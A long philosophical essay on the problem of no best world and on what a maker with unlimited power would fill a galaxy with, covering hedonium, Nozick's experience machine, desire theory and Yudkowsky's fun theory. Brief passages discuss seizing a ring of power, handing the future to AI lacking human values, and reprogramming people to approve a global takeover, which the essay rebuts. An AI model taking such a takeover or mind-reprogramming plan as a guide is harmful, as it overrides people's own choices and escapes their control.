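*The Best of All Possible Worlds* (Brown and Nagasawa, 2005) gives two reasons to accept the first premise. There seems to be no logical limit on the size of a universe, so you can improve any world full of happy creatures by adding a few more. There may also be no limit on how much pleasure a creature can feel, so you could make the existing ones happier. Both reasons assume that more happiness always makes a world better, which some people deny.

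Even if more happy people are always better, it matters how much better. Suppose you create *n* happy people, and the value of the world is *n*. Whatever number you choose, you could have done better by any amount. Now suppose the value is 100 − 100/*n*. A thousand people give you 99.9, and another trillion would add less than 0.1. There is still no best number, but you lose almost nothing by stopping at a thousand. So the argument is far more troubling for people who think value rises in proportion to numbers than for people who think it levels off.

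Most of the literature on this argument is about God. In *The Problem of No Best World*, Kraay (2010) sets it out as four claims that can't all be true: (1) every world God could make has a better alternative; (2) if what a maker produces could have been better, then, other things being equal, the act of making it could have been better; (3) if the act could have been better, then, other things being equal, so could the maker; and (4) there could be a being of unsurpassable power, knowledge, goodness and rationality. Kraay points out that, unlike the problem of evil, this argument would hold even if evil were impossible.

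Rowe takes the argument to show that if there is no best world, no perfect being created ours. He relies on the principle that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible. *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) quotes his admission that "we are far from proving" this, and finds an important ambiguity in his talk of doing less good than one could. Doing less good could mean performing a worse act or bringing about a worse result, and an act can have a worse result without being a worse act. If I give you the last seat in a lifeboat without knowing who you are, I have acted no worse if you turn out to have a year to live and the next person had fifty.

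A human maker can accept Rowe's principle, because she never claimed that nobody could be better than her. The second premise is a problem for her because it implies that whatever she does is wrong. I'll call the obvious replies to it forgiving the maker, settling for enough, and choosing a pattern.

In *Must God create the best?* (1972), Robert Adams argues that a creator may make a world that isn't the best, since it has no duty to merely possible beings to bring them into existence. If the creatures in a less excellent world have lives worth living, and creating them did them no harm, nobody has grounds for complaint. Choosing them over more excellent creatures needn't be a defect of character either, since it can express grace, which is love that doesn't depend on merit. Rowe replies that creating the best world might still be the morally best act even if it isn't a duty, and that a perfect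 being would perform it.

Whoever is right about God, Adams's reply is about what a maker may do, so it doesn't settle which world is better. Someone might fill her galaxy with ordinary people because she is fond of them, while admitting that wiser and happier beings would have made it a better place. Her choice reflects her love for them and her view of what she is permitted to do, so we would be wrong to infer that she takes ordinary people to be the ultimate good.

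Brown and Nagasawa defend settling for enough with the example of a car whose steering has failed. The car is 50 metres from a bystander who can't move, and it will stop in time only if the brakes take hold more than 20 metres away from her. The further the car travels, the less likely the brakes are to fail, so braking at 22 metres is better than braking at 23, and 21 is better than 22. There is no best distance, because you can always go a little closer to 20. A rule against choosing any option that you could improve on would forbid you to brake at all, which is absurd. Braking at 21 metres is surely fine, though braking at 50 might not be good enough.

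The car case refutes the second premise as it stands, but it is less like making a world than it seems. A driver who brakes at 21 metres gives up only a small chance of success, because no distance could make success more than certain. Her situation resembles the world whose value levels off at 100. If value instead rises in proportion to the number of people, a maker who stops at a trillion is not close to any maximum, so the car case does much less to justify stopping there.

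The maker might protest that nobody can blame her for failing to do the impossible, which is roughly how William Hasker defends God. Kraay replies that making the best world is impossible if there isn't one, but making a better world than this one is always possible. So we can ask why she stopped at a trillion when two trillion would have been no harder, even though we can't complain that she didn't choose the largest number.

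Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder suggest that God could pick at random from the acceptable worlds. Kraay objects that God could always set a higher standard of acceptability, and could improve on any random method by taking the next world up from the one it selects. There is also no way to give infinitely many numbered worlds equal chances that add up to one. But the proposal is still useful to a human chooser, because you learn more about your values by writing down what a world would need before you would be content to stop than by naming a number. The Howard-Snyders' sample standards include that nobody has a life not worth living and that nobody suffers pointlessly.

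The remaining reply is to choose a pattern instead of an amount. Rowe, like Moore, accepts organic unities, and if what you value is a pattern of this kind, adding to it can spoil it. A string quartet isn't better with forty players, and a village where everyone knows everyone can't have a million people. A pattern can therefore have a best size even when matter is unlimited. But you could make a second village, and then a third, and if each adds as much value as the last, more is always better again. To avoid this, you have to say that further copies add little or nothing, and not everyone will want to say that about a village full of people.

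Yudkowsky's question about how fast a mind should grow suggests a better pattern than ever-increasing size. There is no best size, because a larger one is always possible, but there may be a best rate of growth, because a mind can grow too fast as well as too slowly. A child who understood all of mathematics within a few days would miss the pleasure of working it out. Someone who would choose a life of growth at the best rate has learned that they care about the order in which things happen, as well as how much happens.

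### Asking someone wiser

Hanson answered Yudkowsky by imagining a ring of power on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. If he thought that someone else was about to grab it and that he would use it better than they would, he would grab it himself. He would then think very carefully, probably starting with whom to consult, and listen to their advice.

Yudkowsky called this "still something of an evasion". He wanted to know what Hanson himself would advise, not whether Hanson would take the ring. He asked what Hanson would say if the economist Tyler Cowen had the ring and Hanson was one of his advisers. Hanson said he would advise "no sudden moves" and careful thought before doing anything. He couldn't say what he would conclude, because if he already knew, he wouldn't need to think about it. He also saw little reason to work it out in advance for a situation he considered unlikely.

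A commenter objected that about a hundred people die every minute, so many would die during careful thought. Others replied that someone with unlimited power could stop time or bring the dead back. In an empty galaxy nobody dies while you think, but the stars keep burning. Suppose the galaxy will be usable for a billion years. Thinking for a thousand years then loses about a millionth of what the galaxy could have held, so it is worthwhile if it improves the result by more than one part in a million. Bostrom argues similarly, on a larger scale, that for someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

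Hanson's answer is a sensible decision, then, but it reveals only a little about what he values, though more than Yudkowsky allows. You have to choose your advisers somehow. Suppose they deliberate for a century and then recommend hedonium. If you would build it, you trust their judgement about value more than your own. If you would decide you had picked the wrong advisers, you value something you never meant to leave up to them, and you could have said so at the beginning.

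Yudkowsky's plan was also a kind of delegation. He wanted an AI to carry out what people would want after reflection, and he compared this to cutting a pie into equal shares when you could have kept it all. Hanson had objected that such a plan is still Yudkowsky's own "love", imposed on people who might not share it. Yudkowsky replied that you might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy, but he agreed that dividing the pie fairly shows that you value fairness. By the same reasoning, your choice of whom to hand the galaxy to shows something about what you value. If you pick an adviser who shares your values but knows more and thinks better, you are close to asking what an idealised chooser would want.

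A later version of the exercise, by a different writer, tries to rule out this evasion. You become omnipotent and have infinite computing power, but you can do only what you understand well enough to direct every atom yourself. You could copy a strawberry perfectly, but you couldn't simply "cure cancer" or "create friendly AI", because you don't know how. The author grants that building a wise machine and handing everything over to it would be reasonable, but says this would avoid the question of what *you* want.

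With absolute power, the author would end famine, disease and war, prevent accidents, and take the solar system apart to give everyone a space habitat built to their own taste, with teleportation between habitats. People could opt out of any of this. The author says the exercise "hasn't been illuminating yet", but found it entertaining and thinks it might still prove fruitful.

The list is more informative than its author suggests. The author removes evils that nearly everyone recognises, then lets the inhabitants decide what to do with their habitats, and so is again delegating much of the choice. This may be because the author values people's freedom to choose, or because it is much easier to say what is wrong with the world than what a good life would contain once nothing was wrong with it. We can tell which by giving the author an empty galaxy, where no one exists yet to be rescued or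 consulted.

Another, more radical reason to put off the decision is that some kinds of value may not have appeared yet. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg, who studies the far future, suggests that new kinds of value may have appeared as life became more complex, perhaps first with life itself, then with consciousness, and later with a sense of justice. We might be like primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest value there is. This idea is hard to act on because we can't say what we are missing. But it is a reason to leave part of the galaxy unused, and the size of the part you would leave is a fair measure of how seriously you take the idea.

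### When power is large but finite

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that infinity ruins much of it. Large but finite power is much harder to use, they said, because necessity returns and everything Yudkowsky called an excuse becomes a real choice again. Whoever holds it has to decide whether to watch for conflicts and whether to let others become equally powerful.

The commenter is right, and the excuses can hide a person's values, as Yudkowsky feared. If someone fills half her galaxy with warships, we can't tell whether she likes warships or fears her neighbours. But we can ask how much of the galaxy such necessities would use, and Carl Shulman has argued that one of the most obvious would use very little.

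Shulman imagines two civilisations that start to spread through space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can spread just as fast if they wait until there is nothing left to reach before turning their share of the stars into good lives. If they kept stopping along the way to make people happy, the Locusts might take nearly everything.

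In the meantime, the Eudaimonians' probes need to carry only extra instructions for later. Shulman guesses that these might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than the distance between neighbouring stars. This lag would eventually matter over an unlimited distance, but the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so the race ends before the Locusts benefit much from their lead.

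The argument depends on the Eudaimonians keeping their values for billions of years. Shulman thinks they could, because machines can copy instructions far more reliably than animals copy genes. The argument also assumes that they can defend what they have taken. A reader of his essay doubted this, since an attacker might force them to put all their resources into weapons. If Shulman is right, though, the need to compete does not excuse creating a joyless galaxy.

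The thought experiment is much more useful when the imagined power is limited. Someone who thinks there are several ultimate goods never has to rank them if her power is unlimited. She can make a galaxy of scholars, a galaxy of friends and a galaxy of hedonium, and if anyone objects that she has neglected beauty, she can add another. If she has only one galaxy, she has to decide how much of it to give to each good.

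### What one galaxy can hold

Bostrom's rough figures give a starting estimate of how many minds a galaxy could support. He cites one estimate that a star could power 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, using a planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology, and says that a typical estimate for the human brain is about 10<sup>17</sup> or less. On these figures, one star could power 10<sup>25</sup> human-like minds at once, and a galaxy of 10<sup>11</sup> stars could power 10<sup>36</sup>.

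Suppose that a simple mind, capable of little besides bliss, needs only a thousandth as much computing as a human-like one. The same galaxy could run 10<sup>39</sup> of them. You have to fill the galaxy with only one kind. If you choose the human-like minds, what does that imply about how much you value them?

The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Nobody knows how much computing a blissful mind would need. The figure of a thousandth is made up.
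- Both kinds of mind are conscious, and they exist for equally long.
- Every mind of a given kind is worth the same.
- The value of the galaxy is the sum of the values of the minds in it.
- All the computing goes to minds, with nothing set aside for their surroundings, for repairs or for defence.
- You choose the galaxy you think best, whether or not you would want to live in it.

Let a human-like mind be worth *h* and a simple blissful mind be worth *s*. The human-like galaxy is at least as good as the blissful one only if 10<sup>36</sup> × *h* is at least 10<sup>39</sup> × *s*. If you choose the human-like galaxy, you imply that one human-like mind is worth at least 1,000 simple blissful minds.

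Bostrom's figures for stars could be badly wrong without affecting this result, because it depends only on how much computing one kind of mind needs relative to the other. If a star could power only a millionth as much computing, both populations would shrink by the same factor, and the ratio would still be a thousand. In general, if one kind of mind needs *k* times as much computing as another, choosing it implies that it is worth at least *k* times as much.

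Choosing one human-like mind over a thousand blissful simple ones means giving pleasure very little weight, though many people would say without hesitation that a human life is worth more than a thousand simple ones. Suppose that a human-like mind feels as much pleasure as a simple one, and call this amount *p*. Everything else in the human-like life, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, must then be worth at least 999*p*, so pleasure accounts for at most a thousandth of the value of a very happy person's life. Most people who believe in plural goods give pleasure a larger share than that. They could reply that a human-like mind feels more pleasure than a simple one, but even if it feels a hundred times as much, the rest of the life has to be worth at least 900*p*, nine times as much as the pleasure in it.

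Doubts about consciousness can lower the figure. You might be sure that the human-like minds would be conscious but give the simple ones only a one in a hundred chance. If you go by expected value, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, a human-like mind then has to be worth only ten conscious blissful ones. It therefore makes sense to settle what you think about consciousness before concluding that you care a thousand times more about scholars than about bliss.

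We can apply the same method to the quiet villages. Bostrom conservatively supposes that about 10<sup>10</sup> biological humans could live around an average star, which comes to 10<sup>21</sup> in the whole galaxy. This table compares the three populations if values simply add.

| What fills the galaxy | Minds at once | Least each mind must be worth, in simple blissful minds, to justify the choice over bliss |
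|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Simulated human-like minds | 10<sup>36</sup> | 1,000 |
| Simple blissful minds | 10<sup>39</sup> | 1 |

Suppose someone would choose villages of flesh-and-blood people over at least 10<sup>15</sup> times as many simulated people with equally good lives. If values simply add, her choice implies that one biological villager is worth at least 10<sup>15</sup> simulated ones. I doubt that anyone believes this. Ordinary doubt about whether the simulated people would be conscious doesn't explain the choice either, because she would have to think the chance was less than one in 10<sup>15</sup>. More likely, she doesn't think values simply add, or she hasn't grasped how many people she is declining to create.

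You can find out which by changing the numbers. Suppose a simple blissful mind needs half the resources of a human-like one, then a tenth, then a thousandth, then a millionth. At what point would you switch to bliss? If you switch at about a tenth, you value one human-like life roughly as much as ten blissful ones. If you would never switch, however few resources bliss required, then you think either that no amount of bliss is worth a human-like life, or that at some point further blissful minds stop making the galaxy much better.

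If values simply add, a mixed galaxy is almost never best, though many people will want some of each. Let *f* be the fraction of the computing that goes to human-like minds. The total value is *f* × 10<sup>36</sup> × *h* + (1 − *f*) × 10<sup>39</sup> × *s*, which is a straight line when graphed against *f*. The best choice is to give human-like minds all the computing if *h* is more than 1,000 times *s*, and none if it is less. If *h* is exactly 1,000 times *s*, every split is equally good. So if you would firmly prefer a galaxy with scholars, friends and a few star systems of pure bliss to a galaxy with any one of these alone, you don't think that the value of a world is the sum of the values of the separate minds in it.

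## Pleasure, satisfied desire and plural goods as answers

A hedonist, a desire theorist and a pluralist would all advise a friend to look after her health, see people she likes and find interesting work. They would differ only about why these things are good. In ordinary life, pleasure, satisfied desire and the other goods a pluralist recognizes occur together so often that it is hard to tell which of them matters. The thought experiment is most useful for separating them, because someone with absolute power could create minds that have one without the others.

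Suppose you could create any of the lives in this table, and that all of them would last equally long.

| A life you could create | Hedonism | Desire theory | Plural theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant intense pleasure, with no desires or thoughts | Excellent | Worth nothing | Pleasant, but otherwise empty |
| Making great discoveries, wanting nothing more than to make them, and rarely enjoying it | Poor | Good | Good |
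| Constant joy at discoveries that are really nonsense | Excellent | Poor, if the person wanted real discoveries | Pleasant, but without knowledge or achievement |
| Wanting only that a certain pebble stay where it is, which it does, and feeling almost nothing about it | Worth almost nothing | Excellent | Worth almost nothing |

These are theories about what makes a life good. To choose a galaxy, we also need a way to combine the value of different lives. The simplest is the *total view*, on which a world's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it.

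### Hedonism and the utilitronium shockwave

If hedonism and the total view are both true, we should fill the galaxy with hedonium. David Pearce, a philosopher who has argued since 1995 for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, describes what this would involve in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019). He notes that the early utilitarians wrote for legislators, who had no way to maximise pleasure precisely. With mature biotechnology, their theory seems to require us to convert all the matter and energy we can reach, including people and other animals, into fairly uniform matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. Self-copying probes would spread the process at close to the speed of light, first through our galaxy and then through the clusters around it, until the expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach. Pearce calls this a *utilitronium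 shockwave*. A utilitarian can't discount pleasure just because it is far in the future, so she would have to start working towards the shockwave even if it were thousands of years away.

Pearce doesn't recommend the shockwave himself. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview about his book of the same name, he says he is a negative utilitarian, meaning he thinks only getting rid of suffering ultimately matters. He also believes that no ordinary digital computer can be conscious, whatever program it runs. If he is right, running simulated minds on such computers could not produce hedonium.

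According to Pearce, the prospect of utilitronium leaves almost everyone cold. We can turn this reaction into an argument:

1. If hedonism and the total view are both true, the best thing to do with an empty galaxy is to fill it with hedonium.
2. It would be better to fill the galaxy with people who love one another, make things and understand their world, even if they felt somewhat less pleasure in total.
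3. So hedonism and the total view are not both true.

A hedonist could accept this and give up the total view, perhaps because she thinks more and more of the same bliss adds little. A test of hedonism itself compares just two lives of the same length. One belongs to a hedonium mind that feels 100 units of pleasure, and the other to a person with friends and projects who feels 95. If you think the person has the better life, the way we add lives together can't explain that judgment.

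Pearce thinks people reject utilitronium partly because they expect to lose themselves. If your matter became utilitronium, the bliss would not seem to be yours. This is a good reason not to want to become utilitronium, but it doesn't apply to converting an empty galaxy, where nobody exists to lose anything.

He also suggests that most people would shrug if told that some rock on the far side of the moon was going to become utilitronium. He is probably right, which is awkward for hedonists, because if hedonism is true, converting the rock would be one of the best things that has ever happened. People who shrug don't object to the conversion, but they don't seem to think it is good either.

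The best reply for a hedonist is that we are judging hedonium from the outside. We imagine a grey slab or a building full of machinery, but all of its value is in how it feels. Pearce points out that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long, or that they lose their sense of identity during it. This suggests that few people would want a much more intense ecstasy to stop. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom says that people who look down on pleasure might easily change their minds if they could sample the pleasures that advanced technology would make available.

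This reply weakens the argument, since nobody who rejects hedonium has felt anything like it. But you can want a pleasure to continue without thinking that nothing else matters, and most people who would like more sex would not give up everything else in their lives for it. Sampling the pleasure might not make someone a better judge, either. Pearce mentions that rats that haven't eaten for days won't cross an electrified grid to reach food, but will cross it to stimulate their brains' reward system. We would not conclude that stimulation is better for a starving rat than a meal. We would want to ask someone who remembered hedonium perfectly and no longer felt its pull. Such a person may not exist, because hedonium might leave no memories, and the memory of a feeling is usually fainter than the feeling itself.

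A hedonist might add that we dislike hedonium because it is strange. We can check this by varying strangeness and simplicity separately. Imagine a galaxy of gas clouds that have no faces or families and spend millions of years on a kind of art we could not perceive. Now imagine a galaxy of ordinary-looking people who lie on warm beaches forever, blissfully happy, and never think. The clouds are much stranger than the sunbathers. If you would still rather create the clouds, strangeness isn't why you dislike hedonium.

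### Gradients of bliss

Pearce himself proposes a world in which people are guided by what he calls gradients of intelligent bliss. We now learn that something is wrong through pain and boredom. We could get the same information from a fall in happiness, if we noticed the difference. Suppose people's moods range from −10 to +10, where 0 is neutral, and we add 100 to all of them. A woman who touches a hot stove now drops to 90. She still pulls her hand away because everything else feels better, but she never feels bad.

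Pearce thinks the differences matter because uniform bliss is inconsistent with intelligence. If everything is equally rewarding, a mind can't learn from its mistakes or criticize its own ideas. He cites Jo Cameron, whose genes give her an extremely happy temperament, as someone scientists should study to find out how such a life works. He says raising a person's usual mood need not change her values or relationships, which is largely why gradients of bliss appeal to people who dislike utilitronium.

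A strict hedonist would accept gradients of bliss only as a compromise. If the average mood is 100 and the highest possible is 110, she would prefer everyone to feel 110 all the time. She accepts less only because someone has to look after the universe, and minds in uniform bliss can't. With absolute power she would lose this reason, since nothing in the world she makes would need looking after. If you would still choose gradients of bliss then, you must value something that intelligent minds have and uniform bliss lacks.

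Pearce also suggests a hybrid in which the shockwave would convert everything except an island, or an archipelago, of minds that live on gradients of bliss. He admits that this is theoretically inelegant, but it would satisfy people who don't want to be utilitronium and don't care what happens to distant rocks. In an empty galaxy there is nobody to satisfy, so a hedonist would convert the island too, and someone who would still set it aside is not a hedonist.

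### Nozick's experience machine

The most famous argument against hedonism concerns one person's life. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine*, which Shea (2017) describes in *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds*. Neuroscientists would give you whatever combination of experiences you would find most pleasant. Inside the machine you wouldn't know that you were in it, but every two years you could wake up and choose what to experience next. You wouldn't have to stay outside to help other people, because they could plug in too. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and his argument usually takes this form:

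1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine is better for you than any less pleasant life outside it.
2. Some less pleasant lives outside the machine are better for you.
3. So hedonism is false.

Nozick supported the second premise by saying that we want to do certain things, be a certain sort of person, and have contact with the world outside our heads. You can't be brave in the machine, because you are never in danger, or generous, because nobody is there to receive anything.

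But people may also refuse to plug in to Nozick's experience machine for reasons that have little to do with hedonism. Shea points out that you would have to forget your decision to plug in and anything else that might make you regret it. Losing so much of your memory threatens your identity, and Nozick compared plugging in to suicide. To avoid this problem, Shea describes a machine that also contains human-like artificial minds whose welfare matters. You could make friends with them and help them, so you wouldn't need to forget where you were. If you would refuse Nozick's machine but accept this one, you don't object to living in a simulation as such.

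The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that we can't judge such a machine until we know whether you would be alone in it, how wrong you would be about the simulated world and about the real one, and whether you would know that you were in it. In the version he thinks most revealing, you have lived in the machine all your life, and nobody else there is conscious. Your friends are crude puppets that vanish when you look away. If you are a physicist, the machine gives you observations that don't fit even the simulated world's own laws. You have one chance to leave for the real world. You would have a somewhat worse balance of pleasure and pain there and couldn't do much to improve that world, but you could make real friends and understand real things.

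A hedonist who knows that the balance of pleasure would be worse outside the machine needs no other reason to stay. Carlsmith would usually leave, though he hesitates when the difference in pleasure is large. Because his version starts you off in the machine, a mere preference for the life you are used to, which experimenters have studied, would favour staying.

In Carlsmith's version, the machine also makes you reason badly. One of his readers objected because he suspected that a person whose thoughts it had manipulated in this way would not really be him. This detail is better left out, since false friends and false data are enough to test whether you care about reality.

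We could also compare Einstein's life with one that felt exactly the same but in which his discoveries were fake. Carlsmith points out that even someone 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose the real life, because the two lives are equally pleasant and reality might matter, so the choice reveals little about how much they value reality. You could learn more by making the fake life gradually more pleasant until you would switch to it. The amount of pleasure you would give up shows how much you care about the discoveries being real.

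Carlsmith doesn't think everyone has to care. He has a friend who would happily plug in if the world's problems were solved, and Carlsmith is glad to think of his friend getting what he wants. Desire theorists can agree that the machine would be good for this friend and bad for a physicist who longs to know the real laws of nature. A pluralist who thinks knowledge is good in itself must say the friend would be missing something too, even if he never minded. The machine therefore tests these two theories against each other, as well as against hedonism.

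### From one life to a galaxy

You can refuse the experience machine for yourself and still think that a galaxy full of such machines would be the best one you could make. Suppose Clara refuses to plug in because she would have to forget her daughter. Given an empty galaxy, she might fill it with minds that live in experience machines from the beginning, since none of them would have a daughter to forget. Because she refused out of attachment to her own life, we can't tell from her refusal whether she is a hedonist.

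Someone can also make the opposite pair of choices. Daniel would plug into an experience machine, because he thinks that only pleasure makes a life good for the person who lives it. But he might not fill a galaxy with these machines, because he also thinks that a world is better if it contains justice, even when this benefits nobody.

Asking a maker about contact with reality requires a case in which nobody plugs into an experience machine. Suppose you can create one of two galaxies with the same number of conscious minds. In the first, they live together in towns, where they fall in love and sometimes quarrel, and each feels 100 units of pleasure. In the second, each lives alone among puppets that never disappoint them, and feels 110 units. The minds in the second galaxy have never lived any other way and will never discover that their companions are puppets.

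A hedonist has to choose the puppets. If you would choose the towns, you think that real company and whatever comes with it are worth at least 10 units of pleasure to each person. You can't explain this choice by saying that someone would have to forget their past or abandon their family. A dislike of simulations can't explain it either, because the towns might be simulated too. Even then, their inhabitants would love people who loved them back, and their physicists could discover the laws you had given their world.

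### Desires made to order

If desire theory is right, the best galaxy is the one with the most satisfied desire. You could change the galaxy to suit its people's desires, but it would be much easier to create people who want whatever the galaxy already contains. At the extreme, you could make minds whose only desire is that a pebble stay where it is, and give each of them a pebble.

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom describes two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. Neither economic growth nor absolute power could satisfy both of them, so a maker who accepted desire theory would create people who didn't care about coming first. She would have a similar reason to leave out the desire to understand the universe if satisfying it took a great deal of computing.

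The pebble-lover does well however we measure satisfaction. Suppose a scholar has 100 desires and satisfies 80 of them. If we go by proportion, the pebble-lover wins with 100 per cent. If we count satisfied desires, we can give the pebble-lover a million pebbles and a desire about each one. Counting strong desires for more wouldn't help the scholar, because the maker can make the desires about pebbles as strong as she likes. The argument against desire theory is then short:

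1. If desire theory is true, the pebble-lover has a better life than the scholar.
2. The pebble-lover does not have a better life than the scholar.
3. So desire theory is false.

Designing people to be content is more sinister when those people already exist. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about unlimited power warned that if you imposed a single utopia, everyone who wanted a different one would hate you. Another replied that you could make everyone happy by design and reprogram them to approve of whatever you did, so that nobody would complain or need free will any more.

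Other readers were unimpressed. One said that this would be a more complete takeover of the world than anyone has ever managed. Another pointed out that nobody would complain if you blew up the Earth either, because they would all be dead. This reader thought the plan should be judged by what people would say if they knew about it beforehand and could see how it would turn out.

The commenter, however, had a serious defence of making people happy against their will. We prevent suicides even though the person wants to die, partly because we expect them to be glad later. A person will have many more desires in the future than they have now, so the commenter questioned why present desires should take priority. On this argument, a man made happy against his will would be glad of it for the rest of his life.

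The defence fails because the two kinds of gladness have different causes. When we stop a suicide, we expect the person to be glad because of things he already cares about, such as his children or his work, and he may not be glad. The man you reprogram would thank you even if you cut off his legs, so his thanks are no evidence that you did him any good.

Desire theorists usually reply to cases like this by saying that only some desires count. They might count only *informed* desires, those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts. This wouldn't exclude the pebble-lover. You could teach it physics and music and tell it why you made it, and it might still want only for its pebble to stay put. The people you reprogrammed could also know everything you had done and approve of it.

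Alternatively, desire theorists might count only *unmanipulated* desires. This explains much better what is wrong with reprogramming, because you replaced the man's own desires without giving him any reason to change his mind. But the pebble-lover had no earlier desires for you to replace. If its desires don't count because you designed them, then the desires of a scholar you designed don't count either, and no life you create can be good.

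If the theory excluded desires that someone designed to be easy to satisfy, it would exclude some that seem to count. For example, parents who live by the sea may bring up their daughter to love swimming because she will always be able to do it. The pebble-lover seems to bother us because of what it wants, not how it came to want it. Someone who says this has begun to judge desires by their objects, as a pluralist would.

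A desire theorist's most promising reply is that creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good. On this view, an unsatisfied desire is like a debt. It is good to repay a debt, but borrowing money and repaying it doesn't make you richer. The galaxy of pebble-lovers would then be worth no more than an empty one. But the same would be true of a galaxy of scholars and friends, because you would have to create their desires too. So you can't use this reply if you would rather create the scholars than leave the galaxy empty.

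In a related case, Shea considers a virtual world that might attract careless or cruel users. Its designers could protect the inhabitants by making them masochists who enjoy their injuries. The inhabitants would then get pleasure as well as what they want, so their lives would be good according to both hedonism and desire theory. If you would still hesitate to create these people, you need some other account of what makes a life good.

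### Plural goods and the theory of fun

According to a plural theory, we should fill the galaxy with rich and varied lives, in which people love one another, learn, achieve things and enjoy themselves. Most people find this the most attractive galaxy so far. Yudkowsky goes further and thinks leaving out a single ingredient could destroy almost all the value. He meant this partly as a warning about handing the future to artificial minds without human values, but it is also a claim about what is good.

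Yudkowsky imagines a mind that shares nearly all our values but never gets bored, and so might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that valued our feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would feel the thrill of discovery without discovering anything. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this last case is possible.

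Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is much stronger than pluralism. Suppose we score a world from 0 to 10 on each of consciousness, novelty and contact with reality. If we add the scores, a perfect world is worth 30 and one that lacks only novelty is worth 20. His claim requires something like multiplying the scores, which makes the perfect world worth 1,000 and the one without novelty worth nothing.

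Multiplying is plausible for consciousness, since many people agree with Sidgwick that nothing has value without it. It is much less plausible for novelty. Many of us would be disappointed by a galaxy that repeated its happiest afternoon for ever, but at least one of Yudkowsky's readers said he would still think it better than a galaxy of gravel. You can think that novelty is good in itself and that a world without it is still worth quite a lot.

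Yudkowsky's *fun theory* is his attempt to work out what a good unlimited future would contain. Part of it concerns challenge. Suppose you play a computer game to collect gold, and someone makes the game easier so that you can collect it faster. If more gold per hour made the game better, the best game would be a screen displaying "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that some goals are good to pursue as well as to reach. To value them properly, we have to judge a whole stretch of time, not only the state of the world at the end.

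Yudkowsky doesn't think this is true of every goal. If you had worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years and an alien offered you one for thirty dollars, you should buy it, because even one patient's suffering matters more than the fun of solving the problem. So a maker who values challenge need not put cancer into her world, and could give people races to run instead. He thinks a race is worthwhile only if it has real rivals and a real chance of losing, and if the runner experiences it and relies on their own skill and willpower.

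One reader doubted that judging a whole stretch of time makes any difference, because our memories of the past are part of the present. You can test this by comparing two worlds you could create. In one, a woman begins at the summit of a mountain with a full set of false memories of climbing it. In the other, she begins at the bottom and climbs. At the top, her mind would be the same in both cases. If you think it better to let her climb, and not merely because she would enjoy it, you care about what happened as well as what she remembers.

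Fun theory also needs an account of what counts as new. *Seq Rerun In Praise of Boredom* (MinibearRex, 2013) summarises Yudkowsky's view that we don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but we do want to tire of replaying one level of a video game. We also don't want a slight change in pixel colour to make it count as a different game. A maker who valued variety would have to draw these distinctions herself, or she might fill a galaxy with trillions of copies of one game that differ only in their shade of blue.

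Someone who could redesign minds might prefer to remove boredom. *Against Against Boredom* responds to a proposal of this kind with a toy moral theory in which an agent acts to keep as many future states as possible within reach. A mind that never got bored might settle into one activity and lose its other options. But options are mainly useful to someone who may want to use them. If a mind will be perfectly happy repeating today forever, it is hard to see what it loses by being unable to do anything else, unless novelty is good in itself.

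Repetition need not cause boredom. A man could live through the same delightful day a million times, forget it each night, and never be bored. A hedonist would find nothing wrong with his life. If you think he would be better off with a million different but equally delightful days, you value novelty itself. If you don't, you only wanted to spare people boredom, which you could do just as well by removing the feeling.

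### When nothing needs doing

Fun theory assumes that people will find something worth striving for. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would be left to do if technology had made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose and we could change human nature however we liked. *Book Review*, an essay on the book, explains that most earlier writers imagined shallow utopias, where people still have problems but handle them better. Bostrom goes much further, as the philosopher Matthew Hammerton describes in a review also called *Deep Utopia* (2024). Bostrom calls losing your job to a machine shallow redundancy. In deep redundancy, you don't need to exercise, because tiny robots can condition your body while you sleep, or to study, because an AI can edit the knowledge into your brain.

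Many people find this world bleak, although it contains no poverty or disease. Agatonović (2025) notes that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. But people can also realise themselves in work that nobody needs, as amateur musicians do. The harder problem is that some people want their efforts to make a difference. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Nobody could do this in Bostrom's utopia, because the machines would already have produced anything of value that a person might have contributed.

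Part of Bostrom's answer is artificial purpose, his term for self-imposed goals like those in golf. Some goals would also depend on particular people. The Independent gives his example of making a gift by hand to express your feelings for someone you care about. Even a machine that made better scarves could not make one you had knitted. Bostrom also questions why a life must produce value to be meaningful. You could orient yourself towards the good by loving and appreciating it, which would be easier in a world with more of it. If life in utopia did have somewhat less meaning, its other pleasures might compensate. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh meaning against pleasure, so we can't tell whether the pleasures would make up for the loss.

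*Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) argues that we may never run out of important things to strive for. Once one kind of advanced being starts to copy itself, its descendants will multiply until they compete for the available resources. A superintelligence that wanted to turn a mountain into candy, for example, would have to contend with ten thousand others that had different plans for it. This competition might still involve a good deal of cooperation.

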